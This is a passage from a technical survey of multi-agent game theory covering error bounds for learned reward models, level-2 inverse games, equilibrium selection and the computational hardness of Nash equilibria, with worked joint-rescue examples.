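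This doesn't overturn Foster and Young's theorem, because there are only countably many programs, and a prior over them covers a negligible share of continuously distributed payoffs. It also isn't a practical algorithm, because a reflective oracle is at best limit-computable. A program can produce guesses that eventually become correct, but it can't determine when they have. All the players must also share the same oracle before they meet, as N-PACE players share their starting estimates.

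Another solution is to give up perfect rationality. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about the others' strategies, tests it against their recent actions and adopts a new one if it fails. The players' strategies need only be within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to their beliefs. A player who is nearly indifferent can then randomise, so the argument from exact indifference no longer applies. These players don't need to know one another's payoffs or learning rules. Methods in which a player's rule doesn't depend on the others' payoffs are called uncoupled, and they have limits, particularly in how long they take to reach an equilibrium.

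## When reward models are wrong or disagree

Reward models learned from behaviour are never exactly right. A small error does limited harm if all players share it, but if each player has its own model, even a tiny error can ruin the outcome.

### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose all players of a matrix game work from the same learned reward functions, and no learned reward is off by more than $e$:

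$$|\hat r_i(a) - r_i(a)| \leq e \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every joint action } a.$$

An expected reward is an average of these entries, so it is also off by at most $e$, whatever strategies the players use. Let $\pi$ be a $d$-approximate Nash equilibrium of the learned game. If player $i$ switches to $\pi_i'$, its true gain is

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \leq \left[\hat V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) + e\right] - \left[\hat V_i(\pi) - e\right] \leq d + 2e.$$

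So $\pi$ is a $(d + 2e)$-approximate equilibrium of the true game. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues prove this shared-model bound in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019), which studies games whose payoffs can only be sampled from a simulator.

The bound can't be improved. Suppose searching is worth 1 and a successful rescue only 0.8, but the players have learned 0.9 for both, so $e = 0.1$. Then all-help is an exact equilibrium of the learned game, but in the true game each player could gain $0.2 = 2e$ by searching instead.

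Swapping the two games in the proof shows that every equilibrium of the true game is a $2e$-approximate equilibrium of the learned one, but it may not be an exact one. For example, if the players of the standard joint-rescue game learn a reward of 1.2 for a rescue and 1.3 for searching, all-help is no longer an equilibrium of their model, and they will find it only if they also look for approximate equilibria.

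The number of players doesn't appear in the bound if the Nash gap is the largest gain and each player maximises only its own reward. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) derives a bound of the same form for $n$-player Markov games. By contrast, the bound in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* is $2ne/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $n$ arises because every player in that method maximises the sum of all $n$ learned rewards, so the errors add up.

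The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from playing over many steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.05$, a player with its own reward could gain up to 1 by deviating, out of a maximum return of 10. A lemma by Freihaut and Ramponi is more precise because it weights each error by how often its state and joint action occur, either under $\pi$ or when one player deviates from it. Errors at states and joint actions that never occur in either case do no harm.

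Making $e$ small for every joint action takes a lot of data. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives a formula for the number of samples needed when players can try any joint action and see noisy rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, two players with two actions each need 289 samples of each of their 4 joint actions. Ten such players need 647 samples of each of their 1,024 joint actions. Players who only observe behaviour are worse off, because some rewards may not affect it.

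### When each player predicts the others

A player who knows its own reward needs the others' rewards only to predict what they will do. Let $\sigma$ be the true distribution of the other players' joint actions and $\hat\sigma$ the player's prediction. The total variation distance between them is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a_{-i}} \left|\hat\sigma(a_{-i}) - \sigma(a_{-i})\right|.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing $\hat\sigma$ with $\sigma$ changes the expected reward of any action by at most $\delta$. Let $b$ be the player's best response to its prediction and $b^*$ the best response to what the others really do. Writing $u$ for the expected reward, the player loses

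$$u(b^*, \sigma) - u(b, \sigma) \leq \left[u(b^*, \hat\sigma) + \delta\right] - \left[u(b, \hat\sigma) - \delta\right] \leq 2\delta.$$

This prediction bound doesn't require the players to share a model. If every player plays a best response to a prediction that is within $\delta$ of the others' actual play, their strategies form a $2\delta$-approximate Nash equilibrium. When $\delta$ is small, best responses to perceived teammates, as in Wu and colleagues' method, therefore come close to an equilibrium.

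The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of players grows. When players act independently, the distance between two joint distributions is at most the sum of the distances between the individual players' distributions, a standard fact that *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) uses in its proofs. If a player mispredicts each of its $n-1$ opponents by $t$, it can lose up to $2(n-1)t$. For $t = 0.05$, that is 0.10 with two players and 0.90 with ten, which is nearly the whole range of rewards.

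Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound, but they can also grow with the number of players. In the two-player joint-rescue game, suppose Ann predicts that Bob will help 67% of the time, but he helps only 62% of the time. She helps, and earns 0.93 on average instead of the 1 she would get by searching. With ten players, all nine others must help, so Ann should help only if each of them does so at least 95.6% of the time. If she predicts 96% but the true rate is 91%, she helps and earns 0.64 on average. After dividing the payoffs by 1.5 to scale them to the range 0 to 1, her loss is 0.05 with two players and 0.24 with ten.

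Errors also build up over the steps of a game. For two-player zero-sum Markov games, *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) bounds the change in value between two policies for one player by the total variation between them. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) gives a bound that multiplies the number of steps by the sum of the errors at each step, so if the error per step is constant, the bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

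A small error in someone's estimated reward can cause a large error in their predicted behaviour. If Bob is nearly indifferent between helping and searching, changing his reward by 0.01 can switch him from one to the other, which makes $\delta = 1$. Reward errors have less effect on predictions of noisy players. Under the logit rule with two actions, if Bob's expectations of Ann stay the same, an error of $e$ in his rewards changes his probability of helping by at most $e/(2\lambda)$. For $e = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this bound is 0.1.

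*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) discusses what happens when a player's model of its opponent is wrong. If the model is slightly off, the player does only slightly worse, but a full best response to a badly wrong model can leave the player open to exploitation. The model can also become outdated if the opponent changes strategy. Players can protect themselves with risk-averse strategies, but they may then gain less from exploiting the opponent.

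### Different games and different equilibria

The proof of the shared-model bound starts from a single set of strategies that is an approximate equilibrium of one learned game. When each player solves its own learned game, there may be no such set. Ann plays her part of the solution to her game and Bob plays his part of the solution to his, and the combination needn't be an equilibrium of either game.

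Suppose a successful rescue is worth 1.005 to both Ann and Bob. Ann has learned Bob's value exactly, but Bob's estimate of hers is 0.995, which is 0.01 too low. In the game Ann has learned, both helping is the better of two equilibria, so she helps. In the game Bob has learned, Ann would never help because searching always gives her more, so he searches. Ann therefore gets 0 and could gain 1 by searching instead. If both players had used the same model with this error, neither could have gained more than 0.02 by deviating.

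Players can fail to coordinate even with perfect reward models. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara play the three-player joint-rescue game and each knows exactly what the others want, but Ann and Bob aim at all-help while Cara aims at all-search. Ann and Bob receive 0, and Cara receives 1. Ann or Bob would gain 1 by switching alone to search, and Cara would gain 0.5 by switching alone to help. The largest gain is therefore 1 and the sum is 2.5, even though $e = 0$. The prediction bound still holds, but it is of no use because each player was certain of a joint action that didn't happen.

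If each now responds to what the others just did, Ann and Bob search while Cara helps. From the next round on, all three search.

The same failure occurs in motion planning. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) distinguishes a "shared brain", which computes one equilibrium for all players, from "separate brains", where each player computes its own. In its chase example, the pursuer's planner finds an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, while the evader's planner finds one in which it turns left. Each player then plans against a strategy the other isn't using. To reduce this risk, a player can run its planner several times and keep predictions from different equilibria.

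### Level-2 inverse games

Someone watching Ann help while Bob searches might conclude that Bob doesn't care about the rescue. The usual "level-1" methods make the expert-peer assumption about every player, so they don't allow for the possibility that Bob has misjudged Ann. That requires a level-2 model, which includes each player's estimates of the others' rewards. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) develops such a model for games with continuous actions.

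Let $\theta^{ii}$ be the true parameter of player $i$'s reward and $\theta^{ij}$ player $i$'s estimate of player $j$'s parameter. Player $i$ uses its own list $\Theta^i = (\theta^{i1}, \dots, \theta^{in})$ to define everyone's rewards, finds a local Nash equilibrium of the resulting game and carries out its own part. The observed behaviour combines these parts, each from a different hypothesised game. While solving its game, player $i$ acts as if the others used the same list, so the model allows for wrong estimates but not for players who know that others may be wrong about them.

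The observer works backwards from the behaviour to all the lists. If it sees each player's actions $y^i_t$ with Gaussian noise, it looks for the estimates that minimise

$$L(\hat\Theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert u^i_t(\hat\Theta^i) - y^i_t \right\rVert^2,$$

where $u^i_t(\hat\Theta^i)$ is the action that player $i$ would take if $\hat\Theta^i$ were its list. There are $n^2$ parameter vectors to find instead of $n$, so 25 for five players. But each term depends on one player's list, so a computer can work on the players in parallel. Khan and colleagues differentiate the equilibrium conditions to find out how each action depends on the parameters, and then use gradient descent.

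#### Why the search can go wrong

Gradient descent is sure to find the best answer if the loss is convex, meaning that its value halfway between two guesses never exceeds the average of their losses. Khan and colleagues prove that the loss isn't convex even for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In their counterexample, two players push a shared state from $(1, -1)$ towards zero. They compare two guesses about how much the first player cares about the remaining distance, a weight $q$ whose true value is 0.1:

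| | First guess | Second guess | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $q$ | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Loss given in the paper | 0.0612 | 0.6025 | 0.4041 |
| Loss from the formula above | 0.0019 | 0.1815 | 0.0816 |

The counterexample to convexity fails because the paper's figures are distances between predicted and observed actions, whereas its loss is half the squared distance. The average of the distances 0.0612 and 0.6025 is 0.3319, which is less than the midpoint's 0.4041 and makes the loss appear non-convex. With the correct losses, the average is 0.0917, which is above the midpoint's 0.0816.

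The claim is still true. In this game, the first player's predicted push is $q/(2+q)$ of the distance, so $L = (q/(2+q) - 1/21)^2$. Guesses of $q = 1$ and $q = 9$ have losses of 0.082 and 0.594, which average 0.338, but their midpoint, $q = 5$, has a higher loss of 0.444. The loss flattens because a player who already cares a lot hardly changes its behaviour if it cares even more. The guesses differ only in the first player's own reward, so the difficulty doesn't come from beliefs about others. The algorithm may settle on a wrong explanation, and which one it finds depends on where it starts.

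#### How wrong a level-1 observer can be

Khan and colleagues also bound the smallest loss $L_1$ that a level-1 observer can achieve when the players actually disagree. In a linear-quadratic game, the equilibrium conditions are linear equations with a matrix $M$ that depends on the rewards. If $z^i$ is the solution of player $i$'s hypothesised game and $\theta$ contains the true rewards, then

$$L_1 \leq \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}\big(M(\Theta^i) - M(\theta)\big)}{\sigma_{\min}\big(M(\theta)\big)}\,\lVert z^i \rVert\right)^2,$$

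where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest factors by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound is zero if everybody's estimates are right and grows as they move away from the truth. A lower bound compares each player's matrix with a kind of average over all players, and Khan and colleagues take it to show that disagreement makes level-1 predictions worse.

Disagreement doesn't always do this. Suppose two players push a one-dimensional state from 1 towards zero. Each has a weight of 1 but believes the other's weight is 2. Player $i$ pushes by $q_i/(1 + q_1 + q_2)$, using its own list of weights, so both push by a quarter. A level-1 observer can fit this with zero loss by giving both players a weight of one half, which is only half their true weight.

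In simulated linear-quadratic games, level-2 inference fitted the data much better than level-1 inference when the players' estimates differed widely. A better fit alone isn't evidence that the inferred beliefs are right, because every level-1 model is also a level-2 model in which the players agree. The best level-2 fit can therefore never be worse than the best level-1 fit.

#### Deadlock between two cars

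Two simulated cars drive side by side on a two-lane road, and both want to be in the same lane. Each car knows its own target but may be wrong about the other's. Khan and colleagues ran 64 simulations of 15 seconds each, with different combinations of estimates of the targets. When each car knew the other's target, they completed the lane change safely. With moderate errors they usually still succeeded, sometimes after aggressive manoeuvres. Larger errors often led to deadlock, with neither car giving way, though some deadlocks resolved themselves. Khan and colleagues don't state how many runs ended in deadlock.

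They then gave an observer noisy positions from a run in which the cars got stuck and later sorted themselves out. At first, level-2 inference wrongly attributed the deadlock to each car believing that the other was aiming for the middle of the road, which was also where the algorithm started all its estimates. Once the second car began to change lanes, the algorithm quickly recovered what that car believed about the first.

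The algorithm never fully recovered what the first car believed about the second, because this belief stopped affecting the first car's actions once the cars had separated, and the data from then on contained no further information about it. The algorithm did correctly infer that the first car expected the second to prefer the other lane. The joint-rescue game has a more extreme case. A player who gets 2 for searching will search whatever it believes about the others, so nobody can learn those beliefs by watching it.

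The formulation covers $n$ players, but the experiments had two, and the observer was not one of them. Khan and colleagues leave for future work the case where the players themselves plan with level-2 inference.

### Inferring which equilibrium the others are aiming at

Knowing everybody's rewards and beliefs about rewards may still not be enough to settle on an equilibrium, as Ann, Bob and Cara found. Theorists have proposed many rules for picking one, but *General Social Agents* (2025) notes that none has won general agreement. It applied one rule, the Harsanyi–Selten procedure, to 1,487 symmetric two-player games. In 467 of them there was only one symmetric equilibrium. In 328 of the rest, the procedure picked an equilibrium that was better for both players than any other. It picked a risk-dominant one, which is safer for players who are unsure of each other, far more often. In the two-player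 rescue game, all-help is better for both, but all-search is risk-dominant because helping is worth only 0.75, less than searching, if the other player is equally likely to do either.

Players who think alike can sometimes coordinate without an explicit rule. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) examines which games language models can solve without communicating. In one example, two independent copies of a model both choose option A and receive payoffs of 3 and 2, while the randomised equilibrium would give each only 1.2. Thinking alike is a disadvantage when players need to do different things. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two identical robots between two charging bays. In a perfectly symmetric situation, they make the same choice whatever strategy they use, so they never occupy separate bays.

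#### A robot that follows the humans' choice

An agent can also watch the others and infer which equilibrium they have in mind. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, do this for a robot moving among people. They assume that the robot knows everyone's costs and that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium, perhaps through subtle cues. The robot has to infer which one and follow it.

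It cannot list all the equilibria, so it works with a sample:

1. It draws random starting strategies for all players and runs a game solver from each. Different starts can lead to different local equilibria.
2. It gives every equilibrium found in this way the same weight.
3. At each time step, it solves the game again from each previous solution and predicts where everyone will be.
4. It increases the weight of equilibria whose predictions match what happened, relative to the others, and merges duplicates.
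5. It plays its own part of the equilibrium with the highest weight.

Peters and colleagues tested the method on players whose paths cross in an open space. Two players have two kinds of equilibrium, depending on who goes first, while three players have eight. In two of the eight, all the players circle the centre, and the other six are the possible orders of passing. Over 100 simulations, the method predicted the three players' movements better than a baseline that picked an equilibrium at random, especially in the middle of the encounter, when the players resolve the conflict.

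When the robot took part, inferring the equilibrium lowered the costs of all three players. It also lowered every player's costs in 100 five-player simulations, where the robot benefited even more because a random choice was less likely to match what the others were doing.

With three players, updating one equilibrium took just under 2 milliseconds, so the robot could follow 50 of them almost in real time. With five players, the method needed 150 starting strategies. Updating all of them took 19.7 seconds on a single processor thread, and an average planning step took 3.2 seconds, much longer than the 0.1-second time step. Running the updates in parallel would help. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) also identifies checking and keeping track of all equilibria as a substantial computational burden.

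The robot can't infer an equilibrium that no starting strategy leads to, just as a Bayesian player can't learn a reward profile missing from its list. Peters and colleagues simulated the humans as players who followed an equilibrium, and left a study with real people to future work.

For decentralised play, a more important assumption is that the humans lead and the robot follows. If everyone follows, two players can end up swapping actions. Suppose Ann helps and Bob searches. Ann sees Bob search and infers all-search, while Bob sees Ann help and infers all-help, so next time Ann searches and Bob helps. The three players in the earlier example fare better. Cara has seen two people help, and if she assumes that players make mistakes 10% of the time, the odds in favour of all-help are 81 to 1. Ann and Bob have each seen one person help and one search, which favours neither equilibrium. If Ann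 and Bob stick to their original aim, all three help in the next round.

#### Uncertain rewards and other ways to agree

Later work combines uncertainty about the equilibrium with uncertainty about rewards. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026), a robot knows only its own objective and has to infer the other agents' objectives. In *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (2025), a robot meets four others where their paths cross, without knowing the game they are playing. The robot learns from noisy recordings to predict several possible behaviours, and adapts these predictions as it observes the others.

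If we allow for both kinds of uncertainty, the same behaviour can have several explanations. Cara may search because a rescue is worth little to her, because she thinks it is worth little to Ann and Bob, or because she knows everyone's rewards and expects all-search. Khan and colleagues list reasoning about competing hypotheses as an open challenge.

Limited communication can settle some of these questions. Probine and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, study when a team should communicate to rule out poor equilibria instead of preparing for all of them. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, propose "belief play" for ships that keep some of their preferences private. The ships know the priorities maritime law sets for everyone,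 and their private preferences may only add detail to these. Lercher and colleagues prove that such additions can remove equilibria but never create new ones.

Each ship can therefore solve a game with its own full preferences and only the legal preferences of the others. Its list of equilibria includes every true one and perhaps some false ones, which the ships eliminate by exchanging lists. In the rescue game, suppose the public information suggests that everyone values a rescue at more than 1, but Bob privately values it at 0.9. Ann's list contains all-help and all-search, while Bob's contains only all-search, so they can discard all-help without Bob revealing his reward. Lercher and colleagues prove that belief play recovers exactly the true equilibria, and test their framework on seven encounters involving two to four vessels. If several equilibria remain, the ships still need a common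 way to choose one.

Players who meet repeatedly may settle on one equilibrium because of how they learn. In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), players explore more or less depending on how well they are doing. In the long run, this favours approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest reward any player gets, after each player's reward is transformed. If every player's reward is transformed in the same way, the favoured equilibrium in the rescue game is all-help. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to Markov games and shows that the players' exploration rules determine which approximate equilibria survive. The equilibrium that players learn isn't always good for outsiders, since competing firms may learn one with collusive prices.

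Experience from earlier games can also affect which equilibrium players reach. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (2024) simulates three players in a stag hunt that succeeds only if all three take part, as in the joint-rescue game. The players carry over expectations from an earlier game of Chicken, in which one of them always ended up defecting. Playing an easier hunt first, where two hunters are enough, built trust and moved them towards the better equilibrium of the harder hunt.

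## Which equilibria separate players can compute

Even if every reward model is correct, so that each player knows the whole game, each player must still compute an equilibrium alone. How hard this is depends on the kind of equilibrium and the kind of game.

### Why Nash equilibria are hard to find

A problem is tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Nobody has found such an algorithm for Nash equilibria. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) recall in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that finding one is PPAD-complete in matrix games with two or more players.

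PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Each amounts to finding an end of a path in a huge network of arrows, where at most one arrow enters each point and at most one leaves it. The search begins at the start of a path, so an end must exist. Following the arrows will reach it, but the path may be exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that it belongs to this class and that a fast algorithm for it would solve every other problem in the class quickly.

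Equilibria are easy to compute in two-player zero-sum games. The opponent gains from hurting the player, so each player can plan for the worst case and use a linear program to find its best strategy. In a general-sum game, the opponent has its own goals, which may not involve hurting the player. Each player's probabilities must make the other indifferent between the actions the other uses, but those actions aren't known in advance. If we guess both sets of actions, we can find the probabilities by solving linear equations, but with 20 actions per player there are about a trillion pairs of sets to try.

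The hardness proof builds games whose equilibria encode arithmetic, because a large number of guesses doesn't rule out a faster method. In a small group of players, one player's equilibrium probability can equal the sum or product of two others', or indicate which of them is larger. Enough of these groups together can encode any PPAD problem. Two players can then represent all the original players. Each chooses which original player to act for and what that player does, and an added game of matching pennies penalises a representative who neglects any of them. Chen and Deng completed the two-player case in 2006.

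The result concerns worst-case computation time as games grow, so it doesn't prevent a computer from solving the joint-rescue game instantly. It also assumes, without proof, that some PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Proving this would also prove that P differs from NP, which the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still listed as an open question in December.

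### No-regret learning

Coarse correlated equilibria are much easier to reach. Suppose the players repeat a matrix game for $T$ rounds, with policies $\pi^t$ in round $t$. Player $i$'s regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single action in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_i = \max_{a_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ r_i(a_i', \pi^t_{-i}) - r_i(\pi^t) \right].$$

Let $\sigma$ be the average of the players' joint distributions. The most player $i$ could gain by playing a fixed action instead of following $\sigma$ is $\text{Regret}_i / T$. So if every player's average regret goes to zero, $\sigma$ approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, for any number of players.

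Simple algorithms such as Hedge can keep a player's average regret low. Hedge gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total reward the action would have earned so far. With $m$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, a well-chosen learning rate keeps the average regret after $T$ rounds below $\sqrt{\ln m / (2T)}$. With two actions, 139 rounds are enough to bring it below 0.05, regardless of the number of players. Each player needs to know only what its own actions would have earned, not the other players' rewards.

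Mazumdar and colleagues list some drawbacks of this result. There can be many coarse correlated equilibria, so the players again face the problem of equilibrium selection. They may also need a shared signal to play one, like the coin in the earlier rescue example.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can even include dominated actions, which are worse than some other action whatever the others do. Suppose Ann can also help the slow way, which always gives her 0.1 less than ordinary helping but is just as useful to Bob. When a shared coin lands heads, Bob helps and Ann helps the slow way. When it lands tails, both search. Ann's expected payoff is $(1.4 + 1)/2 = 1.2$. If she opted out by fixing an action before the toss, she would get at most 1, as in the earlier example, so she has no reason to opt out. She would get 1.25 by following the coin but helping the ordinary way. The definition doesn't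 cover this change, because it compares $\sigma$ only with actions fixed before the toss. Hedge would gradually drop the slow way, since its total payoff is always behind that of ordinary helping, but the no-regret guarantee alone doesn't rule it out.

### Learning without the others' payoffs

No-regret learning is uncoupled, meaning that each player adjusts its strategy without using the other players' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied smooth uncoupled rules, which adjust each player's strategy based on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs. They proved that no such rules lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single Nash equilibrium are considered.

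Matching pennies shows why. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that players A and B show heads, and suppose they change at rates $F_A(x, y)$ and $F_B(x, y)$. If $y = 1/2$, A is indifferent, so any $x$ could be A's part of the equilibrium, depending on B's payoffs. A's rule can't see those payoffs. For the rules to come to rest at the equilibrium in all these games, A must stand still whenever $y = 1/2$, so $F_A(x, 1/2) = 0$ for every $x$. The same goes for B. Close to the equilibrium, the players' deviations therefore follow

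$$\begin{pmatrix} \dot{x} \\ \dot{y} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a \\ b & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x - x^* \\ y - y^* \end{pmatrix},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the rules. The zeros mean that neither player corrects its own deviation. The matrix's eigenvalues add up to zero, but both would need negative real parts for the deviations to die away exponentially. At best the players circle the equilibrium.

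The theorem doesn't cover rules that use memory and chance, such as the hypothesis testing described earlier, but these rules can be slow. Hart and Mansour (2010) proved that if players initially know only their own payoffs, the amount of information they must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players.

Reward models remove this obstacle. If A knows B's payoffs, it can compute $x^*$ and move directly to it. But reward models don't remove the computational obstacle, because PPAD-hardness holds even for an algorithm that knows every payoff.

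### Hardness in Markov games

Any Markov game can be written as a matrix game in which each action is a complete policy, so no-regret learning works in principle. But the number of policies is exponential. Foster and colleagues asked whether a more efficient algorithm could give every player low regret when all of them run it independently. They proved three negative results:

- If PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this with two players whose policies depend only on the current state.
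- Under a slightly stronger assumption about randomised algorithms, the same holds with three players and policies that may depend on the whole history.
- If the game is unknown and the algorithm has to learn it by playing, the number of plays it needs grows exponentially with the number of players. This result needs no unproved assumption.

The first two results hold even if the algorithm knows the whole game, so correct reward models don't help. They also hold for a central algorithm that controls all the players, so the difficulty comes from requiring the players to randomise independently in each play of the game, not from decentralisation itself.

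The proof shows that low-regret play could be used to find a Nash equilibrium. If the players had low regret over $T$ plays, their average play would be a coarse correlated equilibrium that mixes only $T$ sets of independent policies, which Foster and colleagues call a sparse equilibrium. They build Markov games from a two-player matrix game so that an observer can learn to predict play drawn from such a small mixture. The observer treats the $T$ sets as equally likely hypotheses and updates by Bayes' rule. As in the grain-of-truth argument, this limits the observer's total forecasting error, here to $\log T$. The observer can therefore soon forecast each player's action probabilities accurately despite the correlation between players. If no player can gain by exploiting such forecasts, their play must at some point be close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game.

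This is consistent with Mao and Başar's result, because their players share a random seed. Foster and colleagues show that without a shared seed, the policies used during learning can't guarantee low regret. Stationary coarse correlated equilibria, in which players use the same rule at every step, are also intractable.

### Potential games

Decentralised learning does reach Nash equilibria in some classes of games. The best known after two-player zero-sum games are potential games, in which a single function $\Phi$ tracks every player's incentives:

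$$r_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - r_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = \Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and all actions.}$$

Suppose the players take turns and each switches actions only if it gains. Every switch raises $\Phi$, so no joint action repeats. Since there are finitely many joint actions, the switching must stop, and it stops only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching. If players switch only for a gain of at least $\varepsilon$, the number of switches is at most the range of $\Phi$ divided by $\varepsilon$.

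The joint-rescue game is a potential game. A player who switches from searching to helping gains 0.5 if all the others help and loses 1 otherwise. With five players, this gives

| Number of helpers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential $\Phi$ | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −3.5 |

If three players help at the start, they switch to searching one after another until everyone searches. The group can reach all-help only if at least four players already help, and with exactly four, the searcher has to move first. The potential is highest at all-search, even though the players are worse off there than at all-help, because it measures incentives to switch rather than how well the group is doing.

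Taking turns matters because players who switch at the same time can keep swapping actions, as in the previous section. An exact potential also requires the players' rewards to be closely related. For example, none exists if Ann values a rescue at 1.5 and Bob at 2. Improvement steps still end there, because the proof only needs $\Phi$ to change in the same direction as the moving player's reward. In matching pennies, improvement steps cycle, so not even this weaker kind of potential exists.

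A Markov potential game applies the potential-game condition to values and policies instead of rewards and actions, and the condition must hold from every starting state. Leonardos and colleagues introduced this class in 2021 and proved that players who each follow the gradient of their own reward reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, as reported by Chen and Li (2022) in *Decentralized Policy Gradient for Nash Equilibria Learning of General-sum Stochastic Games*.

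A game with several states may have no potential even if the game in each state has one. Suppose Ann and Bob each show heads or tails in the first state, which pays nothing. If the coins match, they move to a state where Ann gets 1 and Bob gets −1, and otherwise to one where the payoffs are reversed. In each state taken alone, actions don't affect rewards, so a constant function is a potential. But Ann and Bob want different next states, so the game as a whole is matching pennies, which has no potential.

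Chen and Li's own method covers $n$-player general-sum games without a potential. Each player sees only the state and its own reward. The method converges if the game satisfies the Minty variational inequality. Roughly, this means there are strategies $\pi^*$ such that, whatever strategies the players currently use, following their own gradients doesn't on balance take them away from $\pi^*$.

The joint-rescue game fails this test. Both players' gradients point towards searching at all-search and towards helping at all-help, so a single target would have to be both profiles at once. The same happens in any matrix game with two strict equilibria, and these are the games where players most need help coordinating.

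### Risk-averse quantal response equilibria

Potential games and the Minty condition restrict the game, whereas Mazumdar and colleagues restrict how the players behave. They show that if players choose somewhat randomly and are sufficiently averse to the risk posed by one another's choices, an equilibrium is tractable whatever the rewards.

#### The risk measure

A convex risk measure $\rho$ assigns a cost to an uncertain reward $X$. The cost falls when $X$ improves in every case, and adding a sure amount $m$ to $X$ lowers it by exactly $m$. Mixing two uncertain rewards never costs more than the average of their costs. A standard theorem lets us write such a measure as a contest with an imaginary adversary:

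$$\rho_\pi(X) = \sup_p \left\{ \mathbb{E}_p[-X] - D(p, \pi) \right\}.$$

The adversary replaces the true distribution $\pi$ with a worse one, $p$, but pays a penalty $D$ for moving away from $\pi$. With the entropic risk measure, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by $\tau$, and the reward is worth

$$-\rho_\pi(X) = -\frac{1}{\tau} \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[e^{-\tau X}\right].$$

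A larger $\tau$ reduces the penalty on the adversary's changes, so the player is more risk-averse. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the formula approaches the ordinary expected reward.

Suppose Bob helps 80% of the time. Helping gives Ann 1.2 on average, but at $\tau = 1$ it is worth only 0.97 to her, so she searches, as if Bob helped only 47% of the time. She would need to be 81% sure that Bob will help before helping herself, instead of 67%.

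Ann's risk aversion is strategic because she worries about what the other players will do. Mazumdar and colleagues assume that players don't mind their own randomness. If players did mind it, an equilibrium might not exist.

#### The adjusted game

Let $R_i$ be player $i$'s payoff table, with a row for each of its own actions and a column for each combination of the others' actions. Each player minimises

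$$f_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \sup_{p_i} \left\{ -\pi_i^\top R_i\, p_i - D_i(p_i, \pi_{-i}) \right\} + \lambda_i \nu_i(\pi_i).$$

The last term adds the noise by penalising strategies that are too close to deterministic, and $\lambda_i$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\nu_i$ is the negative entropy, the result is the logit rule. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can lower its own $f_i$ by changing only its own strategy.

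To compute such an equilibrium, Mazumdar and colleagues treat the $n$ adversaries as players, giving a $2n$-player game. This game is easier to solve because player $i$'s rewards appear only in its zero-sum contest with its own adversary. The other real players affect player $i$ only through the penalty $D_i$, which doesn't depend on the rewards.

In the proof, the rewards cancel when we add up all $2n$ losses, leaving a weighted sum of the noise terms, $\sum_i c_i \nu_i(\pi_i)$, and a term that doesn't affect anyone's choices. Starting from any coarse correlated equilibrium of the larger game, we let each player use its average strategy. The equilibrium condition implies that this averaging doesn't lower any player's expected loss. If no $c_i$ is negative, the sum is convex, so averaging can't raise the total loss. Every player's loss is therefore unchanged, and the average strategies form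 a Nash equilibrium of the larger game. The real players' part of it is an RQE.

No-regret learning finds coarse correlated equilibria, so it also finds an RQE. The players can then act independently, without a shared signal. Each player needs to know its own rewards and the others' current strategies, but not the others' rewards. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because an RQE isn't a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

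#### Conditions for two and for n players

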